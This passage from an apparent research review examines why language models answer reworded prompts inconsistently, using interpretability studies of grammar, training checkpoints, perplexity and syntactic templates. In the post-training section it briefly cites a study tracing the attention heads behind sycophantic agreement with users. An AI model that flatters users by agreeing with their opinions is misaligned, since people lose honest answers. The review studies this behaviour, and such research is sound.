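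Attention heads compare vectors called queries and keys to decide which earlier tokens to take information from. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained an autoencoder on these vectors and deleted its features one at a time from a query in an important head. About 11.0 per cent of the deletions weakened the link between plural noun and plural verb by more than half. As a control, they deleted random directions, which had the same effect 11.6 per cent of the time, so they abandoned that autoencoder.

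The best answer to these doubts is to get the same result with different methods. Sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search both provide evidence that number agreement depends on particular directions in hidden states. The shared filler–gap mechanism appears with ordinary patching, which uses no dictionary. The evidence for finer details, such as separate features for people and objects, still comes from a single method.

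### Models and constructions examined so far

The table lists the cases above in which researchers changed activations and measured the effect on a pretrained model's own output.

| Grammatical property | Languages | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb number agreement | English | Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Seven filler–gap constructions | English | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B; Gemma 3 1B and 12B |
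| Eight contexts for "any" and "ever" | English | Pythia 1B |
| Number agreement, pronoun gender and filler–gap questions | 15 in all | mGPT, Tiny Aya, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B |
| Number, gender and tense in translation | English, French, German and Turkish | Llama-3-8B |

The largest of these models has 12 billion parameters. Most of the test sentences are short and come from templates, and most of the languages are widely spoken. The work on number agreement covers only verbs that the tokenizer doesn't split. Pythia's tokenizer has one token for "uphold" but splits "upholds" into "up" and "holds", and Solinsky and Pakhomov don't yet have a clear way to study choices that take several tokens.

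Very little of this research concerns meaning. Number and tense affect what a sentence means, and the contexts that allow "any" depend partly on meaning. But a rewording of a question usually has to preserve who did what to whom, and none of these studies shows how a model represents that information or whether the representation determines its answer.

Outside researchers mostly can't run patching experiments on closed frontier models. Patching requires reading and overwriting a model's activations, and the companies that run these models normally return only text, sometimes with token probabilities. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that even the architecture of such models isn't public. Developers can study their own models, as Anthropic did when it trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders can't repeat that work without the company's help.

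The weights of many much larger models are public, but the computation needed to analyze them is also an obstacle. The quick gradient-based search that Solinsky and Pakhomov used on Pythia missed important features in Gemma and Llama, so they had to test every embedding feature directly. They expect larger models to require either far more computing power or a better way to find promising features.

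### The missing link to reworded prompts

None of these studies connects a grammatical mechanism to a model's failure when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Solinsky and Pakhomov remark that a model may answer yes to a question and no to a slightly different phrasing of it, but they don't test this.

Kumon and Yanaka come closest to linking a grammatical representation to failure on a task. They used HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Many of its pairs use nearly the same words in a different structure. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply that the doctor paid the actor. Scaling the filler–gap heads in an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B by 1.5 raised accuracy from 52.3 to 54.9 per cent, and scaling them by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6 per cent.

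The steady change suggests that these heads contribute to the task. But the model remained very poor at it, since guessing would give 50 per cent. Kumon and Yanaka don't report what happens when they amplify other heads by the same amount. The sentences in HANS also differ in meaning, so the test doesn't measure whether a model gives the same answer to equivalent wordings.

The multilingual studies provide limited evidence about failures because of how they selected examples. In their translation experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues used only sentences that Llama handled correctly, and Boguraev and colleagues trained their interventions only on examples that the model got right. This is reasonable for studying how a mechanism works, but it leaves out cases where the mechanism might have failed.

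Activation patching, as these researchers use it, is also hard to apply to rewording. Their paired sentences match position by position and differ in one grammatical property, so it is clear which activation to swap and what effect to expect. A paraphrase often changes a sentence's length and word order while keeping its meaning. If "The committee rejected the plan" leads to a right answer and "The plan was rejected by the committee" to a wrong one, there is no single position at which the two runs obviously correspond. Researchers would first have to find where the model represents who rejected what in each run.

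## How linguistic representations form during pretraining

Almost all the experiments described so far used finished models. But the argument that inconsistent answers come from pretraining also depends on when a model's grammatical representations appear, what they replace and whether post-training changes them. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights from different points in training. Researchers can study how the representations develop by running the same sentences through each checkpoint and comparing the hidden states.

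Most of the evidence comes from three families of open models. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, has many early checkpoints. OLMo was trained for much longer, and BLOOM was trained on many languages. Each of Pythia's 143,000 training steps (updates of the weights) covers about two million tokens, for a total of about 286 billion.

Published checkpoints can be faulty. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, reports that one widely copied set of files for Pythia-2.8B contained the same weights under different checkpoint labels. A separate report found identical files for steps 0 to 6,300, when models learn a good deal of their grammar.

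### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A researcher could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, but feature 500 in one dictionary would have no particular relation to feature 500 in the next. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. The equations are:

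f = ReLU(Σ W_c x_c + b), summed over all checkpoints c

x̂_c = V_c f + b_c

Here x_c is a token's hidden state at checkpoint c, x̂_c is its reconstruction, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. All checkpoints share the list f of feature strengths, but each has its own matrices W_c and V_c. Column i of V_c is the direction that feature i contributes at checkpoint c. A feature therefore keeps the same index throughout training, while its direction and size can change.

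As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

Σ ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖column i of V_c‖

The penalty grows with the length of a feature's columns, and λ sets its weight.

### How much a feature matters at each checkpoint

Bayazit and colleagues measured how much each feature helped with subject–verb agreement. They used sentence openings such as "The octopi", where "have" is right and "has" is wrong. A feature's effect is the change in a log ratio when its strength becomes zero:

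effect = log(P(wrong) / P(right)) after deletion − log(P(wrong) / P(right)) before deletion

Suppose a checkpoint gives the correct verb, "have", a probability of 0.02 and "has" 0.01, and deleting a feature changes both to 0.015. The log ratio of "has" to "have" rises from −0.69 to 0, so the effect is 0.69. A positive effect means that the feature was helping the model choose the right verb.

The relative effect compares a feature's importance at different checkpoints:

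relative effect at c = |effect at c| / sum of |effect| over all the checkpoints

In Pythia-1B, one feature responds to the word piece "-ans", as in "vans". Of its total effect over three checkpoints, 53 per cent came at 1 billion tokens, 33 per cent at 4 billion and 15 per cent at 286 billion, the end of training (the sum is 101 per cent because of rounding). By that point, its effect had fallen to little more than a quarter of what it was at 1 billion tokens.

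These scores don't measure how large the effects were. They also don't show whether a feature helped or hindered the right verb, because the formula uses absolute values. The table lists more features from the same crosscoder.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
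| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Plural nouns, mostly for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Line breaks | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models first rely on particular words and word pieces, then develop more general grammatical features. The first four rows fit this well, since a model can use endings such as "-ists" to spot some plurals before it has a feature for plurals in general. The later changes fit less well. One feature for regular plurals had almost no effect by the end, while a feature for line breaks became more important.

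Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement rose from chance (about 50 per cent) after 128 million tokens of training to over 90 per cent after 4 billion. It then stayed roughly level while the features kept changing. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend over a longer run. One of its features, for plural nouns that describe people by their jobs or attributes, had no measurable effect at 4 billion tokens but was equally important at 33 billion and at about 3 trillion.

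Bayazit and colleagues identified the ten features in BLOOM-1B that mattered most for number agreement in each language, then counted how many each pair of languages shared. The overlap fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion training tokens, then grew between 55 billion and 341 billion, especially among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi and Arabic, which have more complex agreement, shared fewer features with the others.

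### Features that only seem to disappear

Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects with gradients, but they also deleted the most important features one by one. The deletion results ranked the features in nearly the same order as the relative effect did, with average rank correlations of about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo.

That check can't detect every error. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to compare a base model with its chat version. It found that the penalty on column length can shrink a feature's column to zero in one model even when that model still has the feature. Bayazit and colleagues used the same kind of penalty, so a feature that seems to belong to one checkpoint may also exist at others. Deleting the feature wouldn't reveal the mistake, because that removes only what the crosscoder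 attributes to it.

The crosscoder also reconstructed the hidden states of the finished Pythia less accurately than those of the early one. Replacing the real hidden states with its reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens of training and by 0.54 at 286 billion. The general shift away from word pieces is therefore better supported than any count of the features that appeared or vanished late in training.

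### Readable number, wrong verb

A model can represent grammatical information before its output shows it. The last step in computing a prediction multiplies the final hidden state h by a matrix called the readout, which has one row w for each token in the vocabulary. The model prefers "are" to "is" when

h · (w_are − w_is) > 0

A probe learns its own direction from labelled examples, but the model can use only the difference between these two rows, which are still changing early in training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested the effect of this with prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". By step 512, or about 1 billion tokens, a probe could identify the subject's number almost perfectly in Pythia-6.9B, while the model itself still chose between the two verb forms at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers instead of hidden states,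 stayed near chance, so the probe's success depended on something the model had computed.

To test whether a slow readout causes such gaps, He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The probe predicted how common the next token is, which is not a grammatical property. Early in training, the gap between the probe and the model's output was larger in models with slower readouts. It closed by step 1,024 in two models and by step 2,048 in the one with the slowest readout, and all three ended with similar losses. Because the gap closes during training, it is unlikely to explain why a finished model's answers change with wording.

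A feature's effect on the verb depends on the readout, which in Pythia changes most between about 1 billion and 3 billion tokens. In the crosscoder results, some features that seem to become important between the 1-billion-token and 4-billion-token checkpoints may therefore have been present at the first checkpoint.

### The longer lag in *Lagged Coupling*

Xun reports a much longer lag, in which a property is already readable at the first checkpoint tested but changing it still has little effect at the end of training. The study covers six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to 143,000. Its tasks concern the format of an answer, not grammar. Some test the format alone, while others add distracting cues, a habit the model must override, or a related but wrong pattern.

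Xun trained probes to read the right answer from the hidden states, then measured how well the model's own output separated right answers from wrong ones. Both results are reported as AUC, where 0.5 is chance level. Xun also added the probe's direction to the hidden state and compared the change in output with the change from random directions of the same length. The last column below gives the difference in standard deviations, and Xun treats anything between −2 and 2 as no effect.

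| Step (Pythia-12B) | Probe (AUC) | Model's output (AUC) | Effect of adding the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 8,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.561 | 2.49 |
| 32,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.752 | 1.04 |
| 143,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

The output thus took nearly all of training to approach the level the probe reached at step 1,000. The direction never gained a lasting effect on the output, so the lag before it does can't be measured. Across all sizes and checkpoints, 43 of 48 comparisons showed no effect, four showed harm and one showed a benefit. About two of 48 comparisons would fall outside the range by chance, so the single benefit is weak evidence that the direction helps.

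The full title says that representations become readable "before they become causal", but in this study they hardly became causal. A probe's direction may also be a poor way to change a representation that the model does use. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov greatly shifted the model's choice of verb by changing features selected for their effects. Xun's first checkpoint was step 1,000, so the study can't show that training made the answers readable, since a probe might have done well on an untrained model too.

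Xun set the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the main data, and reports that both main hypotheses remain undecided. The study is a recent preprint by a single author, and a replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 counted as only "weak" support under the study's own rules. It adds to the evidence that a readable direction may not control a model's output, but it does little to establish when grammar begins to affect predictions.

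Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, did study grammar, and their results point the other way. They measured how sensitive the model's prediction loss is to changes along a probe's directions:

share of sensitivity = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient, which shows how small changes to the hidden state would change the loss, and U contains the probe's directions. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues compared this share with the share expected for random directions. They then subtracted the result for a control task with random labels.

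They tracked 12 properties, including part of speech and the type of link between words. Sensitivity first peaked before the probe improved fastest for 11 of them in Pythia-410M and nine in Pythia-1B. For subject–verb agreement, it also peaked before the model's choices improved. These directions therefore seem to matter for prediction at least as early as probes can read them well.

The results don't directly contradict Xun's, because the tasks and measures differ. Squaring the gradients counts every effect, while Xun's average lets helpful and harmful changes cancel out. Gradients are also weaker evidence than interventions.

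### Altering one example

*Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, March 2026) introduced a method based on the idea that if a model treats two examples as the same kind of thing, teaching it something odd about one should change how it handles the other. The method doesn't look for directions in hidden states.

For instance, they fine-tune a model on "A duck quacks" until it prefers "glam" to "duck" in that sentence, usually with one to five updates. They then check whether "glam" has also become more likely in other sentences about ducks:

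transfer = log[(P′(glam) / P(glam)) × (P(duck) / P′(duck))]

P is a word's probability before fine-tuning, and P′ is its probability afterwards. If "glam" rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 in another sentence while "duck" falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the transfer is log 20, or about 3.0. If such transfer occurs in sentences about the bird but not the food, the model probably groups the uses of "duck" by meaning.

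Rozner and Shain applied the method to the ending "-er", which forms nouns like "teacher" and comparatives like "taller". They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to drop the ending in one sentence. Transfer to words of the same kind averaged 1.73, while transfer to words of the other kind was almost zero. An untrained copy of the model hardly separated the two kinds, with an AUC of 0.52 against 0.89 for the trained model.

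In the untrained model, transfer was strong between words that shared a token, whether or not they were the same kind of word, and close to zero otherwise. In the trained model, sharing a token caused almost no transfer between "teacher" words and "taller" words. As in the crosscoder results, training reduced the influence of shared word pieces.

Tokenization still limits the method. The groups were much less distinct for words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, possibly because removing "-er" can turn a multi-token word ("merrier") into a single-token one ("merry"). Weak transfer therefore doesn't always mean that a model failed to group two words.

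Rozner and Shain also tracked filler–gap constructions through Pythia-1.4B's training. They altered a sentence such as "I know who the man liked" so that "him" followed "liked" instead of a full stop. They then tested other sentences with a gap and close matches without one, such as "I know that the man liked him". At step 512, the change transferred about equally to both. By step 2,000 it had begun to transfer more to sentences with a gap, and by step 5,000 it barely affected unrelated sentences.

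This result supports the earlier evidence that filler–gap constructions share a mechanism, and the method doesn't seem to find such structure in untrained models. But fine-tuning changed all the model's weights, so the result doesn't show where in the model the shared mechanism is.

The table puts the Pythia results in order.

| Step | Tokens | Model | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 million | 1B | Subject–verb agreement is near chance | Bayazit and colleagues |
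| 512 | 1 billion | 6.9B | Subject number is readable, but verb choice is at chance | He and colleagues |
| 512 | 1 billion | 1.4B | Changes transfer equally to sentences with and without a gap | Rozner and Shain |
| 2,000 | 4 billion | 1B | Agreement accuracy is above 90% | Bayazit and colleagues |
| 2,000 | 4 billion | 1.4B | Transfer begins to favour sentences with a gap | Rozner and Shain |

By these measures, some basic English grammar appears within the first 2 per cent of Pythia's training. But the tests cover only a few constructions, and none tracks whether a model comes to represent an active sentence and its passive version similarly, which would be more relevant to reworded prompts.

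### What post-training changes

Most people use assistants rather than base models, so it matters whether post-training rebuilds the base model's grammatical representations or reuses them. There is little direct evidence. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) used patching to find the attention heads that control verb endings in 29 languages. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, instruction tuning left the similarity between languages largely unchanged.

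That fits with reuse but doesn't establish it, because Gidi and colleagues compared languages within each model and never matched heads between the two versions. Languages could share heads before and after tuning even if the heads had changed. A direct test would change the same grammatical feature in both versions of a model and compare the effects on the verb.

For abilities other than grammar, closer comparisons of base and tuned models mostly suggest that tuning reuses existing attention heads and strengthens some of them. Yang and colleagues found lexical task heads in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For most tasks, the base versions had fewer of these heads than the tuned versions, but the two sets largely overlapped and had comparable effects. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the heads involved when the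 base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B agree with a user's opinion. The ten strongest late heads had almost identical average effects in the two versions (0.118 and 0.117), while the ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect after tuning (0.116 against 0.051).

Minder and colleagues found that many features that seemed unique to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were also present in the base version. The features that were unique to the chat version concerned things like refusals, false information and personal questions. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), however, cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues as evidence that instruction tuning makes deeper changes. In that study, instruction tuning altered attention heads and rotated the representations in other parts of the model towards users' tasks.

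Tests of grammatical behaviour also give mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compared base and tuned Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an". The tuned models were clearly better at choosing "is" or "are" to match a number later in the sentence, even though the base models could produce the right number.

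*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) examined how often models reuse grammatical patterns from the previous turn of a conversation. In all eight pairs of models, the tuned version reused more patterns than the untuned one, but the difference reversed once the analysis controlled for the size of the text being compared. Neither study shows whether tuning changed the underlying representations, since a tuned model could behave differently by using the same representations in a new way.

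## How familiar wording and sentence patterns can stand in for meaning

Some possible causes of prompt sensitivity have little to do with how a model represents grammar. A model may do better with wording that was common in its training text. It may also learn to associate a sentence pattern with a topic or a type of answer, and then answer according to the pattern even when the words mean something else. In both cases, the model would be relying on a surface feature of the prompt instead of its meaning.

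### The frequency explanation

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether models perform better when a prompt's wording is familiar. In one task, OPT-175B, a base model with 175 billion parameters, sorted news articles by topic. Its accuracy depended heavily on the question that followed each article.

| Accuracy (%) | Question after the article |
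|---|---|
| 71.2 | "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" |
| 68.2 | "What is the best way to describe this article?" |
| 52.4 | "What is this article about?" |
| 40.9 | "What is this piece of news regarding?" |

Gonen and colleagues suspected that the better questions resembled text the model had seen more often. They searched OPT's training text for their 108 questions on this task but found only nine of them word for word. They therefore used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model:

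perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

Here P is the string probability and n is the number of tokens. In the earlier invented example, "The dogs bark." had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷ over four tokens, which gives a perplexity of about 43. A model that gave 43 tokens equal probability at each step would have the same perplexity. The perplexity of "The walruses bark." is about 286.

For most tasks, the researchers produced about 100 to 180 wordings. They had GPT-3 paraphrase a few handwritten prompts, then had a translation model put the results into other languages and back. If familiar wording helps, accuracy should fall as perplexity rises, giving a negative correlation. The table shows the results for OPT-175B and Bloom, a multilingual model of similar size.

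| Classification task | Correlation, OPT-175B | Correlation, Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammaticality | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

Perplexity predicted accuracy well for some tasks but hardly at all for others. The relationship was more consistent when the models translated single words. With OPT-175B, the correlation between a prompt's perplexity and the score of the right translation was between −0.44 and −0.48 for all nine target languages. Choosing low-perplexity prompts raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom, which is small compared with the 30-point range in the first table.

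Low perplexity may partly reflect the question's length, because perplexity here is calculated over both the article and the question. The article comes first, so it contributes the same amount of surprise under every wording. If the question's words are easier to predict than the article's, a longer question lowers the average more than a short one.

### 550 prompts that differ in grammar

Leidinger and colleagues tested the frequency explanation with 550 handwritten prompts. The prompts varied in mood (question, order or statement), voice (active or passive), tense (past, present or future) and modal verb (such as "must" or "might"). They ran the prompts on five models, each with 1.3 or 30 billion parameters, using six datasets.

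Common grammatical forms had no consistent advantage. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, LLaMA-30B was right 73.9 per cent of the time with passive prompts and 67.6 per cent with active ones. OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned model with 30 billion parameters, scored about 96 per cent on film reviews with prompts in the past or future tense but 90 per cent with prompts in the present tense, even though the present-tense prompts were closer to those used in its instruction tuning.

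The largest gap between modal verbs was 17 points. OPT-30B classified 82.9 per cent of a set of short film reviews correctly when the prompt asked "Must you find this movie review positive?", but only 66.0 per cent when "might" replaced "must". These are odd questions, and the two verbs don't mean the same thing. Active and passive prompts are better evidence about rewording that preserves meaning, and the differences between them are smaller.

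Perplexity didn't explain the results. Its rank correlation with accuracy was statistically significant in only 15 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Six of these correlations were negative, as the frequency explanation predicts, but nine were positive. The results also support the worry about prompt length. In 26 of the 30 combinations, accuracy correlated with perplexity and with prompt length in opposite directions, as one would expect if longer prompts tended to have lower perplexity.

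The results for one prompt are especially hard to explain by frequency. With "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie", the small version of OPT-IML reached 97.6 per cent accuracy on IMDB, its best result there, but did barely better than chance on the other set of film reviews. Frequency can't explain the difference, because the wording was equally common in the training text both times.

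The two studies may disagree partly because they made their prompts differently. Repeated machine paraphrasing and translation can produce awkward sentences, which perplexity may be good at detecting. The handwritten prompts were mostly short, simple sentences that differed in one respect, so there was less awkwardness to detect. Both studies scored answers by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, which can exaggerate the effect of wording.

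### Later tests of familiarity

Most later work has found that familiarity is at best an unreliable guide to how well a prompt will work. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found no definitive correlation between perplexity and performance in any of the models it tested, including Llama models. Llama models and ChatGPT were also close to chance at judging which of two paraphrases would work better. A predictor that used the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-chat was near chance too.

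*FamiCom* (2024) reports that the link between perplexity and accuracy is no longer obvious in tasks that need more reasoning steps. It proposes combining a prompt's familiarity with a measure of the task's complexity. This fits the idea that a model must do more than recognise a request to answer it.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) did not use perplexity, but instead searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, for the closest match to each original prompt and paraphrase. Most of the paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on their task were no closer to FineWeb text than the original prompt. FineWeb is only a stand-in for the unpublished training text of a model like Llama 3, but the result is still evidence against a simple rule that familiar prompts do better.

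Perplexity may also be too coarse a measure, because it weights every word equally, including words that don't affect the answer. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ in a few important words and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words.

The best recent evidence for the frequency explanation comes from Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*. They had GPT-4o-mini reword the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, producing ten versions with common words and ten with rare ones. They scored each version by the frequencies f of its K words:

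sentence frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

The comparison included a problem only if three annotators agreed that its most and least frequent versions both meant the same as the original. This left 738 of the 1,319 problems. All three models scored about eight points higher on the more frequent versions.

| Model | Accuracy with rare words (%) | Accuracy with common words (%) |
|---|---|---|
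| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 88.8 |

The formula ignores word order, so it gives "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same frequency. The result is therefore about familiar vocabulary, not familiar grammar. It also doesn't separate a word's frequency from its complexity, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to use "less common, more complex words" in one set and "more common, simpler words" in the other. Complex words might make a problem harder for a person too.

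Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved the rare version of a problem, it solved the common version as well. If so, the effect is unusually regular, since random changes would sometimes favour the rare version. This is hard to reconcile with Faghih and colleagues' results, in which gains and losses from rewording often nearly cancelled out. The scores in Lu and colleagues' tests are also surprisingly low. Even with common words, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, which scored 77.8 per cent on the original problems in Faghih and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different sets of problems, but the paraphrases or the scoring may also explain part of the gap.

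### Nonsense prompts that work

A prompt can work well without familiar wording. *Unnatural language processing* (2023), by Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, compared ordinary prompts with meaningless ones on simple factual questions. An algorithm produced the meaningless prompts by searching for any five tokens that made the model more accurate. To ask which continent a place belongs to, people wrote prompts like "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". The algorithm found "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", which worked better.

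| Model | Prompts | Average accuracy (%) | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | Human | 29.5 | 600 |
| OPT-350M | Machine-generated | 43.4 | 40,900 |
| OPT-1.3B | Human | 28.8 | 400 |
| OPT-1.3B | Machine-generated | 46.1 | 30,300 |

The models' perplexity was about 70 times as high on the machine-generated prompts, yet their accuracy was 14 to 17 percentage points higher. At least these small models, then, can answer correctly without familiar wording.

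Gonen and colleagues limited their claim to reasonable prompts that describe the task, so the comparison doesn't refute it. The comparison also favours the algorithm, which could learn from up to 1,000 solved examples of each type of question, while the people who wrote the ordinary prompts had no such feedback. The algorithm may have found tokens that push the model towards common answers, as "Antarctica" seems to do in a prompt about continents.

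### The same event in different words

Tests on whole sentences can separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) examined the scores that five pretrained models gave to descriptions of simple events. The scores were log string probabilities, or the masked-word equivalent for BERT and RoBERTa. People rated how plausible the same events were.

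The table shows how closely the scores of paired sentences correlated. The last row combines results for two types of event, and its examples have different meanings.

| Change | Example | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop was bought by the teacher" | 0.79 to 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Synonyms | "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" | 0.27 to 0.56 | 0.90 |
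| Roles swapped | "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" | 0.57 to 0.95 | −0.29 to −0.17 |

Kauf and colleagues conclude that the models generalise well between active and passive sentences but only partly between synonyms. The last row makes the first conclusion less certain, because the models' scores remained highly correlated even when swapping the roles changed who did what to whom. Sharing the same main words can therefore be enough to produce a high correlation, which may also explain much of the agreement between active and passive sentences.

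The weaker correlation between synonyms isn't necessarily a failure either, since "teacher" and "bought" are more common than "instructor" and "purchased". But it means sentence probability is a poor measure of whether a model treats two descriptions as the same event.

Comparisons within pairs give better evidence that the models distinguish the roles. In 93 to 98 per cent of pairs, each of the five gave a higher score to a possible event, such as a teacher buying a laptop, than to an impossible one with the roles reversed. They were less reliable when the reversed event was merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring a nanny (74 to 84 per cent). Results were similar for passive sentences. The models could therefore often use the grammar to tell who did what, even though vocabulary had more influence on the overall scores.

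### Sentence patterns that signal a subject

A prompt's grammar could also mislead a model by acting as a cue to the topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of part-of-speech tags. For example, "Where is Paris located?" is tagged adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If many questions about countries follow this pattern and few others do, a model could learn to answer with a country whenever it sees the pattern.

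In their terms, the correlation is spurious when a template is much more common in one domain, or subject area, than in the training data as a whole:

P(template | domain) ≫ P(template)

For example, a pattern might appear in 40 per cent of questions about countries but only 2 per cent of all questions. A model that relies on this pattern would do well on most questions about countries but might give the wrong kind of answer to a question about food that begins with the same pattern.

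Shaib and colleagues used five types of prompt to separate the pattern from the meaning.

| Type | Example | Keeps the pattern | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

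A model that answers "France" to the antonym or disfluent version may be following the sentence pattern, or it may simply associate Paris with France, whatever the question. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers needed to know which patterns the model had learned to link with which subjects, so they created those links themselves.

They took facts about places, people, organisations and creative works from a Wikipedia-based dataset. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own template. A sentence giving a place's country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They then fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 such examples.

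In the in-domain test, the model had to complete each fact in its usual template. The cross-domain test used the same fact in a template from another domain. With the genre template, for instance, the prompt about Paris would begin "Paris — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with". The table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2.

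| Model | Test | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | In-domain | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B | Cross-domain | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B | In-domain | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B | Cross-domain | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B | In-domain | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B | Cross-domain | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

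Shaib and colleagues found that accuracy on exact prompts fell by 41 to 54 percentage points when the template changed, and that the largest model was no more stable than the smallest. The base versions showed the same pattern. Replacing words with antonyms hardly affected in-domain accuracy, even though it should have changed the meaning. They conclude that the models had learned to rely on a link between syntax and domain, and that syntax can override meaning.

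### What the fine-tuned models may have learned

The cross-domain result has a less worrying explanation. The researchers worded the templates neutrally so that they wouldn't reveal the subject, but this left prompts such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" ambiguous. That one could be completed with a country, a river or a famous building. During fine-tuning, the template was the only part of the wording that consistently showed which relation was wanted.

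A model that learned this code was learning the task correctly. When the genre template then appeared with Paris, the prompt had no clear right answer, and a person trained on the same examples would probably have struggled too. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the model ignored meaning, because the prompts contained so little of it. The antonym test has the same problem, since reversing the meaning of a nearly meaningless sentence may not change how a reader would answer.

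In-domain accuracy on the disfluent prompts was between 13 and 24 per cent, even though they keep the same sequence of parts of speech. The models must therefore have needed more than this sequence, perhaps particular words or phrases that remained in the antonym version but not in the disfluent one.

Shaib and colleagues describe how to tell whether a model relies on syntax or on particular words. A model that relies on syntax should do well in-domain on both antonym and disfluent prompts, while one that relies on particular words should do badly on both. OLMo-2 did well on one type of prompt and badly on the other, so its results don't clearly fit either description.

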